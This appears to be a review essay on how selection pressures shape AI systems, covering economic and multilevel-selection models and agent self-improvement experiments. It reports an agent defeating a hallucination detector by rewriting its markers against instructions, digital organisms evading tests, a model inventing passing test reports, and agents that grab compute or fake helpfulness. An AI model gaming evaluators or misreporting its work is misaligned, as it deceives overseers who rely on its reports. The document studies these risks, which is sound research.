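Buyers in this model are sure that every machine on sale is standard, so they accept a signal of 1.099 as readily as a signal of 1. If a regulator scrapped all machines with signals above 1.08, it would remove 2% of the standard copies but 4.5% of those from the mutant that makes 1.01 copies for each one a standard machine makes. The mutant's numbers would then fall relative to standard machines by about 1.6% per generation. No individual buyer would reject machines with signals above 1.08 while mutants were rare, because almost all of those machines would be good.

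The model has no regulator. *An Economy of AI Agents* (Hadfield and Koh, 2025) describes the model's result as a stark failure of the theorem that competitive markets are efficient, and discusses what a regulator would need. AI agents currently lack the registration systems that let courts and trading partners identify people and companies. Regulators could license agents for particular uses and keep records of their past behavior, although agents might be able to erase or falsify those records.

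The 117-fold growth depends on exact self-copying. If successors inherited only half of their parent's excess, the mutant's descendants would make 1.05 copies, then 1.025, and so on, and the line would grow by only about 21% in total. However, AI systems that design their successors could raise *h* deliberately.

The assumption that people cannot edit the software is the furthest from current practice, since developers retrain their models. If developers inspected a random tenth of all machines in each generation and reset any with altered software, the mutant that makes 1.1 copies would stop spreading. In Boudry and Friederich's terms, this would keep the machines domesticated.

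Cowen, who had asked for a formal model, welcomed an earlier draft of this one and suggested changes in Marginal Revolution's *Natural Selection of Artificial Intelligence* (2023). He thought rising costs would make it harder for machines to keep reproducing, but this would help only if the costs were higher for machines that make more copies. In the example, the fixed supply of electricity already limits the stock to two machines, and consumption still falls to zero. He also wanted a richer set of contracts between people and machines, but a contract cannot influence software that always makes *h* copies.

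The model also omits economic growth. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) likewise treats unverified AI activity as a predator on economic output, but describes a stable regime in which output grows fast enough to cover the agents' resource costs and greatly increase human consumption. Rising productivity could offset the losses for a while, but it would not stop self-promoting machines from gaining share.

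### Agents and users that respond to competition

In *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline*, Pinter (2026) studies AI agents that respond to prices. Each firm gives an agent a fixed amount of computing capacity. The agent values the firm's profit, but also a proxy that the owner does not care about, such as passing an evaluation without solving the problem.

When agents throughout the economy divert capacity to the proxy, firms want fewer workers and wages fall. Cheaper labor makes the remaining useful AI work more profitable at the margin, which discourages further diversion. Suppose that 1% more labor raises output by 0.6% and 1% more useful AI work raises it by 0.3%. If every agent diverts half its capacity, the marginal profit from useful work rises by about 62%, compared with only 19% if wages stayed the same.

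This discipline weakens if diversion also makes a loss shared by many firms more likely, such as the failure of a service they all use. Such a loss reduces profits but not the proxy score. If the diversion in the example created a 50% chance of losing 80% of output, expected marginal profit would be about 3% below its original level. The economy can then have one equilibrium with little diversion and another with a lot. Pinter asked frontier AI models for plausible parameter values, and their central estimates implied a single equilibrium with relatively low diversion, but those estimates are guesses.

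Price discipline works only if agents care about profit. Pinter holds the agents' objectives fixed, so the model cannot show whether selection would gradually replace these agents with ones that care less about profit.

Competition can also protect users who compare systems directly. In *Emergent Alignment via Competition*, Collina, Goel and colleagues (2025) consider a user who evaluates several AI systems with different biases and then uses only the best one. They prove that she does almost as well as with a perfectly aligned system, provided that some weighted combination of the systems' goals is close to her own. For example, if each medical model favors a different company's drugs, the biases cancel out in the average. But no weighted average would remove a bias that every system shared, such as a preference for getting extra compute for itself.

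### When selection favors helping humans

In *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*, Lo and Zhao ask how AI systems that help people could survive competition, which is the opposite of Ely and Szentes's concern. In their model, an AI instance either puts all its resources into replication or devotes a fraction *c* of them to a service to humans. The service may leave people better able to support AI, but that benefits every lineage, including those that contributed nothing. Lineages that help therefore need an advantage that the others don't share.

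That advantage can come from shared failures. In each cycle of training and deployment, there is a probability *p* of a failure that hits every instance at once. People then restore helpful instances with probability *s* and other instances with probability 1 − *s*. If people never make mistakes (*s* = 1) and AI systems cannot restore themselves, a lineage without helpful instances dies out at the first failure. For a lineage in which a fraction *f* of the instances help, the average logarithmic growth is

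*p* log *f* + (1 − *p*) log(1 − *cf*)

plus a constant, which is highest at *f* = *p*/*c*. With *p* = 0.02 and *c* = 0.10, selection favors a lineage in which 20% of instances help.

Lineages with mixed behavior grow fastest because their members do not all fail in the same generation, as in Lo and Zhao's model of how fast populations adapt. *Alignment by Socialization* (Brennan, Lo and Zhao, 2026) gives an example in which this mix makes individual members less successful. If the environment rewards one action in 80% of generations and another in the rest, the fastest-growing lineage splits its members 80 to 20 between the two actions. Its members then succeed 68% of the time on average, compared with 80% if they all chose the first action.

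In general, with *k* as a lineage's capacity to restore itself divided by the capacity that people provide, the favored share of helpful instances is

*f* = *p*/*c* − (1 − *p*)(1 − *s* + *k*)/(2*s* − 1),

or zero if this is negative and one if it exceeds one. The formula applies when *s* is above one half. At one half, people restore both kinds equally often and selection never favors helping.

| Accuracy of human targeting (*s*) | Relative self-restoration (*k*) | Favored helpful share |
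|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0 | 20% |
| 95% | 0 | 15% |
| 85% | 0 | 0% |
| 100% | 0.10 | 10% |
| 95% | 0.10 | 4% |
| 100% | 0.21 | 0% |

With these values of *p* and *c*, helping disappears if accuracy is below about 86%, or if AI systems have more than about a fifth of the restoration capacity that people provide.

Rewards during normal operation can have a larger effect than restoration. Suppose people give a bonus, worth a fraction *B* of normal yield, to each instance they judge helpful. If their judgments are correct with probability *s* and helping uses a fraction *c* of normal yield, selection favors helping by every instance when (2*s* − 1)*B* ≥ *c*. With 90% accuracy and *c* = 0.10, a bonus of 12.5% of normal yield is enough.

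### How the advantage disappears

A lineage can use resources to restore itself instead of helping people. With perfect targeting and *c* = 0.10, each unit of resources spent on helping yields ten units of human restoration capacity. If technology improves until self-restoration yields more than that per unit, selection abruptly switches to favoring lineages that do not help at all.

Growth alone can have the same effect if people can provide only a fixed total amount of restoration, because each instance receives less as the AI population grows. Suppose targeting is perfect and *k* is initially 0.05, so selection favors a helpful share of 15%. Once the population has quadrupled, *k* is 0.20 and the favored share is below 1%. If the population can keep growing without human help, the helpful share eventually falls to zero and stays there.

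Accurate targeting may not last either, because the people who evaluate AI systems bear the cost while others share the benefits. Lo and Zhao show that if everyone benefits equally, natural selection among humans eliminates the evaluators. Evaluation can survive only if evaluators keep some extra benefit and enough people already take part. The free-rider problem is real, but the model is a poor guide to how fast it would develop, because selection among humans takes generations and a government could fund evaluation through taxes much sooner.

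People can also restrict the replication of instances they judge unhelpful. Suppose that evaluators never catch an instance that fakes helpfulness and misjudge 10% of other instances. Suppose also that helping reduces an instance's yield by 10%, faking helpfulness by 15%, and escaping human control by 20%. Genuine helpers then reproduce the most only if the penalty removes between about 12% and 56% of an instance's offspring. With a smaller penalty, instances that don't help reproduce more than those that do. A larger penalty selects for fakers, because evaluators wrongly penalize some genuine helpers but no fakers.

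AI systems may also be somewhat helpful, but not enough for people to survive. Lo and Zhao assume that helpful activity raises human population growth and other AI activity lowers it. They drew 400,000 combinations of parameters from illustrative ranges. Without rewards or self-restoration, selection favored enough helpfulness in only 2.4% of them. A bonus of 20% of normal yield raised this to 36%. Nobody has measured most of these parameters, so the percentages are not probabilities of survival, but they suggest that rewarding helpful systems regularly is much more effective than only rescuing them after failures.

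### Where the two models agree and conflict

In both models, serving people reduces how much a system reproduces, and the behavior survives only if people give better treatment to the systems that serve them than to the rest.

The two models differ on how much human error the good outcome can survive. In Lo and Zhao's model, humans can misjudge about 14% of instances before helping disappears, but in Ely and Szentes's, any error eventually destroys the efficient outcome. This is because people respond differently to small deviations in the two models. If a lineage in Lo and Zhao's model reduces its helpful share from 20% to 19%, it immediately loses a twentieth of the instances that perfectly accurate humans would restore after a failure. In the Ely and Szentes example above, a machine that makes 1.01 copies instead of one faces only a 0.5% risk of exposure. Lo and Zhao assume that people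 respond in proportion to the deviation, but Ely and Szentes show that self-interested buyers would not. Lo and Zhao's own analysis of free riding gives another reason to doubt that people would do so without some collective arrangement.

The models also differ on whether dependence on humans protects people. Lo and Zhao find that the human population cannot die out if AI systems cannot restore themselves and human support for them shrinks with the population, because the AI systems then decline too. In Ely and Szentes's model, machines depend entirely on electricity that people control, yet human consumption still falls to zero. The electricity's owners keep supplying it at a price of zero. They could cut the supply, but that would not bring consumer goods back unless someone had kept a machine with the original software.

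## Selection within and between groups of AI systems

The economic models of self-copying machines treat every machine as a separate competitor. But developers often run agents in teams, and companies train families of models. An agent that takes compute from its teammates may outscore them while making the team less productive. Whether this behavior spreads depends on competition both within teams and between them. Biologists call selection that acts at both levels *multilevel selection*.

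### Splitting the selection term

A group can be any set of AI systems that depend partly on one another for success, such as a team of agents on one project, an archive of related designs, or all the models of one company or country. The group's trait value, *Zₖ*, is the mean trait value of its members, and its fitness, *Wₖ*, is their mean fitness.

The one-level Price equation contains the covariance of fitness and trait across the whole population. To split it, start inside a single group *k*. By the definition of covariance, the mean of *wz* in that group is

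Covₖ(*w*, *z*) + *WₖZₖ*.

Averaging this over all groups, with larger groups counting for more, gives the population mean E(*wz*). Subtracting *WZ* leaves

Cov(*w*, *z*) = Cov(*Wₖ*, *Zₖ*) + E[Covₖ(*w*, *z*)].

Putting this into the one-level equation gives the two-level version:

Δ*Z* = Cov(*Wₖ*, *Zₖ*)/*W* + E[Covₖ(*w*, *z*)]/*W* + E(*w*Δ*z*)/*W*.

The three terms are selection between groups, selection within groups, and transmission. The between-group term is positive if groups with more of the trait tend to be fitter. The within-group term is positive if, on average, members with more of the trait are fitter than others in their group.

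*The Price Equation Program* reaches a similar result by applying the one-level equation to the groups, so that selection inside a group appears as a change in that group's trait. This step can be repeated for agents in teams, teams in companies and companies in countries.

*The genetical theory of multilevel selection* (Gardner, 2015) also defines a group's fitness as the average fitness of its members. Other biologists instead count the new groups that a group produces, and the two measures can disagree when groups vary in size. The difference is large for AI, since a company can run a thousand times as many copies of its models without founding a second company.

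### Two teams of agents

Suppose two teams, Red and Blue, have 100 agents each. In Red, 75 agents grab compute from their teammates, and in Blue, 25 do. An agent that grabs has a fitness 0.4 higher than teammates who don't. But grabbing also disrupts the team's work, so Red's mean fitness is 0.7 and Blue's is 1.3.

| Agents | Number now | Fitness | Successors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red, grabbing | 75 | 0.8 | 60 |
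| Red, not grabbing | 25 | 0.4 | 10 |
| Blue, grabbing | 25 | 1.6 | 40 |
| Blue, not grabbing | 75 | 1.2 | 90 |

If successors copy their parents exactly, the transmission term is zero. The covariance inside each team is 0.4 × 0.75 × 0.25 = 0.075, so the within-team term is +0.075. Red's fitness is 0.3 below the overall mean and its share of grabbers is 0.25 above it. Blue's deviations are the same size with opposite signs, so the between-team term is −0.3 × 0.25 = −0.075.

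The two terms cancel, so grabbers make up 100 of the 200 agents both before and after the round. Their share rises within both teams, from 75% to 86% in Red and from 25% to 31% in Blue. The overall share stays at 50% because Blue, which has fewer grabbers, grows from half of all agents to 65%. Someone who monitored either team alone would see the share of grabbers rise.

The balance depends on the gap of 0.6 between the teams' mean fitnesses. With these shares of grabbers, the between-team term is minus one eighth of the gap. If the gap is 0.4, that term is −0.05 and grabbers rise to 52.5% of all agents. If the gap is 0.8, it is −0.10 and they fall to 47.5%. In either case, grabbers gain share within both teams.

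Even a perfect balance in one round may not last. Suppose a team's mean fitness falls linearly as its share of grabbers rises, and agents never change teams. The overall share of grabbers is then 49% after two rounds, 57% after four and about two thirds after five. Red has almost disappeared by then, so selection between teams has little further effect, and the share of grabbers keeps rising within Blue.

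### Breeding hens, beetles and quail by the group

Poultry breeders have faced a version of this problem. Hens in a shared cage may peck one another, sometimes fatally, and a hen that lays well may do so at the expense of the others. In 1982, William Muir began selecting White Leghorn hens by the cage. *Group selection for adaptation to multiple-hen cages* (Muir, 1996) reports that each cage housed the offspring of one father, and that Muir kept or rejected each family as a unit. The cages held nine birds, according to *The prospects of selection for social genetic effects*.

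Annual mortality fell from 68% in the second generation to 8.8% in the sixth, and the number of eggs per hen housed rose from 91 to 237. Most of the gain in survival came by the third generation. Unselected control hens, which lived one to a cage, had 9.1% mortality in the sixth generation, so the selected hens survived about as well in shared cages as the controls did alone. The comparison included no unselected hens in shared cages, so better feed or care could explain part of the improvement.

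*Methods to address poultry robustness and welfare issues through breeding* (Muir, Cheng and Croney, 2014) describes a later experiment that compared three lines from the same commercial stock. One was Muir's group-selected line, another was an unselected control, and breeders had selected the third for about 20 more years on its productivity in single-bird cages.

| Line | Rank for eggs in single-bird cages | Mortality at 58 weeks in 12-bird cages |
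|---|---|---|
| Individually selected | 1 | 89% |
| Group-selected | 2 | 20% |
| Unselected control | 3 | 54% |

In the 12-bird cages, the group-selected hens laid the most eggs. The birds had untrimmed beaks and full light, so more of them died than would on a commercial farm, where farmers trim beaks and dim the lights to limit pecking. The reversal in egg laying still matters for AI, because an evaluator that tests each agent alone cannot detect harm to teammates and may prefer the agents that do worst together.

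Group selection can make behavior either gentler or harsher. In the 1970s, the biologist Michael Wade bred flour beetles by selecting whole populations for large or small size. *The Effect of Conflicting Pressures on the Evolution of Division of Labor* (Goldsby, Knoester and colleagues, 2014) reports that after nine rounds the large populations averaged 178 beetles and the small ones 20. Cannibalism became less common in the large populations and more common in the small ones. Wade formed the groups at random, and *The prospects of selection for social genetic effects* notes that selection on individuals was not effective.

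*Multilevel Selection with Kin and Non-Kin Groups, Experimental Results with Japanese Quail* (Muir, Bijma and Schinckel, 2013) compared two treatments that differed only in how the birds were housed. Both used the same statistical method to select for weight at 43 days and kept 16 birds in each cage, but cage mates were half-siblings in one treatment and came from different families in the other. Weight rose by 1.30 grams per breeding cycle with half-siblings and by 0.13 grams in the mixed cages, an increase not distinguishable from zero. Mortality from fighting and cannibalism was 6.6% among half-siblings and 8.5% in the mixed cages.

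The method estimated each bird's genetic merit partly from its relatives' performance. When relatives shared a cage, the estimate also reflected how they treated one another. Selection could therefore act on social behavior even though nobody measured it.

### What keeps selection between groups strong

Selection can act between groups only if the groups differ. In the two-team example, suppose again that a team's mean fitness falls linearly as its share of grabbers rises, and that half of all agents grab. The outcome then depends on how the grabbers are divided between the teams.

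| Grabbers in Red and Blue | Within-team term | Between-team term | Grabbers overall after one round |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% and 50% | +0.100 | 0 | 60% |
| 60% and 40% | +0.096 | −0.012 | 58.4% |
| 75% and 25% | +0.075 | −0.075 | 50% |
| 90% and 10% | +0.036 | −0.192 | 34.4% |
| 100% and 0% | 0 | −0.300 | 20% |

AI teams could fall at either end of this table. A developer can fill each team with copies of a single agent, so that all the variation is between teams. But if every team uses the same mixture of agents, or the same model with the same software around it, the teams will barely differ, so selection between them will have little to act on.

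Movement between groups reduces these differences. If a fifth of each team's agents are replaced with agents drawn at random from both teams, grabbers make up 70% of one team and 30% of the other. The terms no longer cancel, and grabbers gain 3.6 percentage points in the next round.

Goldsby and colleagues measured this effect with self-replicating computer programs, which are far simpler than language models. They kept 400 groups of up to 25 programs and rewarded individual programs for performing one of five logic tasks, with larger rewards for some tasks than others. At regular intervals the groups competed, and those that performed the greatest variety of tasks replaced others. Groups evolved to perform an average of 4.51 of the five tasks with this competition between groups, and 0.77 without it.

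| Offspring placed in another group | Average number of tasks performed |
|---|---|
| 0% | 4.51 |
| 5% | 2.99 |
| 10% | 2.46 |
| 20% | 2.05 |

Making group competitions ten times rarer reduced the average from 4.71 tasks to 3.85, a smaller effect than that of 5% migration. Some of the damage from migration may come from poor coordination, because migrants join programs that their ancestors did not evolve alongside. The experiment therefore doesn't isolate the effect of weaker group selection, but it suggests that small amounts of mixing can have a large effect.

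AI systems can mix between groups much faster than animals can. A migrating hen leaves its old cage, but a developer can copy an agent into every team at once and keep the original where it is. Muir and colleagues list the complete extinction of failed groups among the conditions that favor group selection. That condition may not hold for AI systems, because when an AI company fails, others can buy its models or reuse its code.

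The effect of copying depends on whether developers copy individual agents or whole teams. In the two-team example, the fittest agents are Blue's grabbers, with a fitness of 1.6, so a developer who picks the best individual performer and installs it everywhere would spread grabbing. If the developer instead replaced Red with a copy of the whole Blue team after the first round, grabbers would fall from 50% of all agents to 31%. The two teams would then be identical, so grabbers would start to gain again unless new differences arose.

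Policing within groups reduces the advantage that selfish members have over their teammates. If monitoring cut the advantage of grabbing from 0.4 to 0.2 while the teams' mean fitnesses stayed at 0.7 and 1.3, the within-team term would fall to +0.0375, and grabbers would drop to about 46% of all agents. Gardner argues that groups will appear designed to maximize their own fitness only if there is almost no selection within them, which can happen because the members are clones or because the group represses competition.

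*From Firms to Computation* (Harré, 2025) models policing with a prisoner's dilemma, a two-player game in which each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both would do better if both cooperated. Defecting saves a player one year in jail, but the model adds a penalty for each defection on the player's record. If that penalty is 0.4 years, a player with three recorded defections faces an extra 1.2 years for defecting again, which is more than the year saved, so cooperating becomes the better choice.

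Developers are in some ways well placed to police agents, since they can log every request for compute and enforce quotas. But Harré's penalty works only if the record stays with the agent. An agent that can start a copy of itself with a clean record escapes it, so the developer would have to keep records for lineages instead of individual copies.

### Relatedness among copies

*Kin selection* explains cooperation in a different way. A trait that is costly to an individual can spread if it helps others who are likely to carry the same trait. Hamilton's rule, named after the biologist W. D. Hamilton, states that selection favors such a trait if

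*rb* > *c*,

where *c* is the cost to the individual, *b* is the benefit to others, and *r* is their relatedness.

In the two-team example, relatedness is the fraction of the trait's variance that lies between teams. The total variance is 0.25 and the variance between teams is 0.0625, so *r* = 0.25. An agent that stops grabbing loses 0.4 in fitness but raises its team's total fitness by 1.6, including its own share. Weighted by relatedness, that gain is 0.25 × 1.6 = 0.4, so it balances the loss, as in the two-level Price equation.

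Relatedness among AI systems can be much higher than among animals. In a team of identical copies, *r* is 1, so selection favors restraint whenever the team gains more from it than the agent loses. This applies only to traits that the copies share. Two copies of a model may have the same parameters but different instructions. If the instructions determine whether an agent grabs compute, the shared parameters do not make the agents related for that trait.

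High relatedness also gives copies no reason to avoid grabbing resources from outsiders. Suppose that every agent in Red grabs compute from Blue and none grabs from a teammate. Red's fitness rises to 1.2 and Blue's falls to 0.8. Agents within each team behave the same way, so the within-team term is zero, but the between-team term is now +0.10. Agents that grab from outsiders but cooperate with one another increase from 50% to 60% of the population. Hendrycks's concern that AI systems would favor their own kind over humans has the same structure.

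These calculations describe which traits would spread over repeated rounds. They do not imply that today's copies will cooperate, because selection may never have acted on how those copies treat one another.

### Does group selection add anything to kin selection?

Biologists have argued for decades over whether group selection is a separate cause of cooperation or just kin selection under another name. Gardner considers the dispute largely empty, regarding the two as ways of describing a single process because both follow from the Price equation. Martins and Nomura (2026), in *Beyond formal equivalence*, reviewed 94 studies of group and multilevel selection. Of the 68 that discussed whether the approaches are equivalent, 12 affirmed it without qualification, 3 rejected it, and 53 took a qualified position, such as accepting that the mathematics is equivalent but not that the explanations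 are.

The choice does not change the prediction for the two teams, but the disagreement over causes matters when interpreting a between-group term. Suppose grabbing added 0.4 to an agent's fitness but harmed nobody. Red would then have a mean fitness of 1.1 and Blue 0.9, because Red has more grabbers. The between-group term would be +0.025, a quarter of the total change, even though belonging to a team had no effect on any agent's fitness.

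Martins and Nomura suggest *contextual analysis* as a possible remedy. This method regresses an agent's fitness on both its own trait and the average trait of its group. In the original example, the coefficients are 0.4 for the agent's own grabbing and −1.6 for its team's share of grabbers. In the harmless case they are 0.4 and zero, which is correct because the team's share of grabbers doesn't affect an agent's fitness there.

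Differences in circumstances can also mislead an analyst. If Blue ran on faster hardware, its higher fitness might have nothing to do with having fewer grabbers. Gardner recommends calculating the covariances separately for each class of individuals with the same nongenetic advantages. For AI teams, this would mean comparing agents with the same hardware and role. A team of one planner and several workers could not then be treated as a single unit, which Gardner sees as a serious limitation of group-level thinking.

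### Models of firms and lineages

Harré extends multilevel selection to firms that employ both people and AI agents, with performance as the trait. The equation divides the change in average performance into selection between firms, selection among the people inside each firm, selection among its AI agents, and two cross terms. The cross terms pair human fitness with AI performance and AI fitness with human performance. They could be large when, for example, an employee gains influence because the agents they control perform well.

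These cross terms do not follow from Price's algebra in the usual way. An exact split of the covariance within a firm would have one part for the people, one for the AI agents, and one for the difference between their averages. The equation also has no separate term for redesign between generations. It is therefore more useful as a list of interactions to measure than as an exact account of change.

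Harré illustrates the framework with an Amazon scheduling algorithm that gave workers less than eight hours between shifts while complying with company policy. Absenteeism, safety incidents and protests followed, and Amazon eventually abandoned the system. Harré interprets this as selection against a bad set of rules. This single case is consistent with that interpretation but doesn't provide an estimate of any term in the equation.

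In Harré's model, firms' internal rules also compete. A set of rules spreads if the performance it produces, minus the cost of enforcing it, is above average. So if monitoring its agents costs a firm more than it gains, selection between firms will remove the monitoring, even if it prevents much larger losses to people outside the firm.

*The Theory of Strategic Evolution* (Vallier, 2025) makes broader claims about lineages that decide how many copies of themselves to run. Under Law 1 of its seven laws, mean fitness never falls as long as the harm caused by the spread of fitter types is smaller than the variance in fitness. The conclusion follows from that condition, but grabbing from teammates can violate the condition. In a single team where half the agents grab, selection alone would raise mean fitness by 0.04 in one round, but the extra grabbing lowers it by 0.16, so mean fitness falls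 from 1.0 to 0.88.

Under Law 3, a system is stable if and only if the feedback between its levels, such as agents affecting companies and companies affecting agents, is below a threshold. Vallier reports a computer-checked proof, but argues in the paper's overview only that weak feedback guarantees stability. Ordinary linear systems with strong feedback can also be stable if one level pushes the other up while the other pushes back down, so the converse, that stability requires weak feedback, must depend on how the theory defines feedback and stability. A stable outcome can also be a bad one. For example, a team in which every agent grabs resources can be stable, because any agent that stopped would do worse than its teammates.

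According to Law 6, systems that can modify themselves without restriction can escape any stable state, so lasting alignment requires limits on self-modification. The law describes which states such systems can reach, but does not give the probability that they will leave a safe state or how long they would take to do so.

### When competition between companies favors resource seeking

Selecting among groups of AI systems instead of individual systems reduces an unwanted trait only if the groups that do best have less of it. *Shifting the Level of Selection in Science* argues that selecting groups favors whatever promotes group success, whether or not anyone understands why. A team inside a company may need its agents to share compute in order to succeed, while the company may need to take as much compute, data and money as possible from its rivals.

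Selection can favor a disposition at one level and disfavor it at another. Suppose that selection within teams changes the average tendency to claim extra compute by +0.075, selection between teams in the same company by −0.10, and selection between companies by +0.05. The total change is +0.025. Within companies, teams with more of this tendency would do worse, yet the tendency would still become more common across the industry.

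The company-level term is the hardest to estimate. Only a few companies train the most capable models, so luck can easily outweigh any effect of a trait on their success. Companies also rise and fall over years, while developers can compare agents within days. Selection between companies may therefore be too slow to counter a trait that spreads within them, although it can be faster when companies imitate each other.

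Selection between groups can favor or oppose resource seeking, depending on who pays for the extra resources. A company that buys compute it doesn't need has higher costs than its rivals, so selection disfavors resource seeking. But if extra compute wins customers, or if others bear the cost through higher prices or a shared power supply, companies that take more will tend to grow. Competition between countries could have the same effect on a larger scale, with fewer groups and no regulator above them.

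## Experiments in which agents are retained by score or by resources

Only experiments can show whether resource seeking or evaluator gaming raises fitness, because mathematical models just show what would follow if it did. In some experiments, researchers let agents reproduce according to their test scores. In others, success depends on energy, money or customers.

To judge what such an experiment shows about selection, it helps to know whether successors inherited the trait, whether anyone measured it before and after selection, and whether the prompts alone could explain the result. Language models often act out situations that their instructions describe, so an agent that fights for food after reading that it will otherwise starve may not have inherited this behavior from earlier survivors.

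### Self-replicating programs

Experiments of this kind predate language models. In 1991 the ecologist Thomas Ray described Tierra, a simulated world in which short programs copied themselves and competed for processor time and memory. Ray started it with a handwritten program of 80 instructions. Mutation soon produced parasites of 45 instructions, which had lost the code for copying and used their neighbors' instead. They spread because shorter programs take less time to copy, not because anyone rewarded them for exploiting other programs. The same year, as Lo and Zhao recount, J. Doyne Farmer and Alletta Belin predicted that artificial organisms could one day take control of their own evolution, which would then be much faster than biological evolution.

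Avida, a later system of the same type, produced a clear case of evaluator gaming. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution*, a 2020 collection of anecdotes by Joel Lehman and colleagues, tells how Charles Ofria tried to stop Avida's programs from evolving to copy themselves faster. He tested each mutant in a separate environment and deleted it if it copied itself faster than its parent. Copying speeds leveled off and then rose again, because the programs had evolved not to copy themselves when they received the test environment's particular inputs. Ofria then made the test inputs resemble the normal ones, and the programs evolved to use their faster methods only some of the time, so some passed the test by luck.

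These experiments do well on all three questions because the programs inherited their code almost exactly, the researchers could measure every program, and there were no prompts. The results show that selection can produce parasitism and gaming. But the programs were tiny and changed by random mutation, so the results don't show how often this will happen among AI systems that design their successors.

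### The Darwin Gödel Machine

In *Darwin Gödel Machine*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) applied selection to coding agents that rewrite their own software. The system keeps an archive of agents, starting with one built around Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model. The model's parameters do not change during the experiment. The first agent has only two tools, one for running commands and one for viewing and overwriting whole files.

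In each iteration, the system picks a parent from the archive. OpenAI's o1 model reads a log of a task that the parent failed and proposes one general improvement, which the parent writes into its own code. The resulting child joins the archive if it runs and can still edit code, whatever its score.

The score matters when the system chooses parents. An agent's chance of being a parent is proportional to

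*s*/(1 + *n*), where *s* = 1/(1 + exp(−10(*α* − 0.5))).

Here *α* is the fraction of tasks that the agent solves and *n* is the number of working children it already has. Among agents without children, one that solves 50% of the tasks has a weight of 0.5 and one that solves 20% has a weight of 0.047, so the better agent is more than ten times as likely to become a parent. Once the better agent has nine working children, its weight falls to 0.05, and the two have almost equal chances if the other still has none. The rule therefore strongly favors high-scoring agents at first, but makes other lineages more likely to be chosen before one takes over.

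After 80 iterations, the best agent solved 50% of the tasks on SWE-bench, a set of real software problems, compared with 20% for the first agent. Zhang and colleagues also ran versions with parts of the system removed. The table includes results on Polyglot, a set of programming exercises in several languages.

| Version | SWE-bench | Polyglot (50 tasks) |
|---|---|---|
| First agent | 20.0% | 14.0% |
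| Full system | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| Best scorer is always the parent | 39.7% | 30.0% |
| First agent writes all the changes | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| No archive, only the latest working agent | 23.0% | 14.0% |

On the full Polyglot benchmark, the gain was smaller, from 14.2% to 30.7%. Always choosing the best scorer did worse than sometimes choosing weaker agents. Two ancestors of the best SWE-bench agent scored lower than their parents before the line recovered, which suggests why. Selecting only by current score could have dropped that line, as with lineage Y in the earlier example.

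The comparison did not hold spending constant. A full run on SWE-bench cost about $22,000, while a run without the archive or without self-improvement cost about $10,000. The full system may still be better at equal cost, but the table does not include that comparison.

Agents in this system inherit code from earlier agents. Li and colleagues point out that ShinkaEvolve, a related system, mostly evolves solutions to problems rather than the software that improves them. Zhang and colleagues' agents could also lose the ability to reproduce. About half of the new agents in the full system could still edit code, compared with a third in the versions without an archive or self-improvement.

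Inherited code that raises an agent's score with one model may add almost nothing after a developer switches to another. When Zhang and colleagues ran their best Polyglot agent, which had evolved with OpenAI's o3-mini, on two Claude models, it scored little more than one percentage point above the first agent on each. Their best SWE-bench agent kept a large advantage after its model was replaced with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, solving 59.5% of the tasks, compared with 19% for the first agent with the same model.

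The experiment shows that selection can raise a score over many rounds of redesign by AI. The published comparisons cover test scores but not how much compute the better agents used, so they do not show whether resource seeking spread.

### A perfect score from deleted markers

Zhang and colleagues observed evaluator gaming in a separate experiment on hallucinated tool use. When its context grew long, Claude 3.5 Sonnet sometimes wrote a command and an imaginary report that all the tests had passed, without running anything. The researchers ran the system for 150 iterations to see whether the agents could fix this.

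To detect imitated tool calls, the researchers had the agent's software add special markers to the log whenever a tool really ran. If the markers appeared in the model's own text, the model was imitating a call. An agent's score, averaged over three tasks, could reach 1 for avoiding such imitations and 2 if the agent also used real tools in every call to the model.

Agent 96 scored 1.67 by honest means. Its ancestors had improved the logging of tool use, then tried ways to handle hallucinations, such as deleting fake tool calls from the output. Agent 114 scored a perfect 2.0 after only two modifications. Despite instructions not to change the markers that the evaluator used to detect hallucinations, it had replaced them with a different log format. The evaluator therefore detected no hallucinations, although the model could still invent results.

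The researchers had hidden the detection code from the agents, and they report that such gaming happened more often when they left the code visible. They found the trick only by looking at what the agent had changed, since it had the best score in the archive.

Agent 114 is a real counterpart to candidate C in the coding example, but C became a parent and agent 114 may not have. The main experiment's parent rule excludes agents with perfect scores because they have nothing left to improve on the benchmark. If the same rule applied here, agent 114 could have no successors, and the paper's account of the case does not mention any. The rule would not exclude an agent whose trick scored 90% of the maximum. The experiment therefore shows that redesign can produce gaming that a score-based evaluator ranks first, but not that the gaming spread.

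Agents in the main experiment could also have cheated by storing answers in their code to raise their scores, because the prompt for o1 included the private tests that decided whether the parent had solved a task. Zhang and colleagues read logs and modifications and found no sign of this. The agent that scored highest on SWE-bench also solved 28.9% of the Polyglot tasks, about twice as many as the first agent, and stored SWE-bench answers could not explain this improvement.

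### Judging agents by their descendants

An agent's score is useful for choosing parents only if it predicts how good the agent's descendants will be. *Huxley-Gödel Machine* (Wang, Piękos and colleagues, 2026) found that it predicts this poorly. The measures that earlier systems used to choose parents had correlations of 0.27 to 0.44 with the long-run success of an agent's descendants, so they explained at most about a fifth of the variation in that success.

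Wang and colleagues instead judge an agent by its whole lineage, which they call a *clade*. They define *clade metaproductivity* as the expected performance of the best agent that the clade will eventually contain. Nobody can observe this directly, so they estimate it from the fraction of tests the clade's members have passed so far.

Suppose that two agents, P and Q, have two children each, and that every agent takes 60 tests.

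| | Agent's own passes | Children's passes | Pass rate of the clade |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 30 | 10 and 14 | 54/180 = 30% |
| Q | 20 | 28 and 33 | 81/180 = 45% |

A rule that used only each agent's own score would choose P, but the clade estimate is higher for Q. Like Harris's lineage exponent, the estimate is based on a system's lineage, but it measures benchmark performance instead of growth.

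The clade estimate correlated much better with long-run success, at 0.78 on SWE-bench and 0.63 on Polyglot. The system that used it also found an agent that solved 56.7% of the SWE-bench tasks, compared with 53.3% and 50% for two earlier methods. The system used less than half as much computing time. The difference in final scores is small, since 56.7% and 53.3% would differ by only two tasks on a set of 60. The correlations matter more here, because they show that the best scorer in one round is often not the best ancestor.

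Judging agents by their clades could reduce the gain from lucky or accidental tricks that descendants don't inherit, but not from tricks that they all inherit, which are the ones that can spread. Suppose that a trick adds ten false passes to an agent's 60 tests, raising its own pass rate by 16.7 percentage points. If none of its nine descendants, each with 60 tests, inherits the trick, the clade's pass rate rises by only 10/600, or 1.7 points. If all of them inherit it, the clade's pass rate rises by the full 16.7 points.

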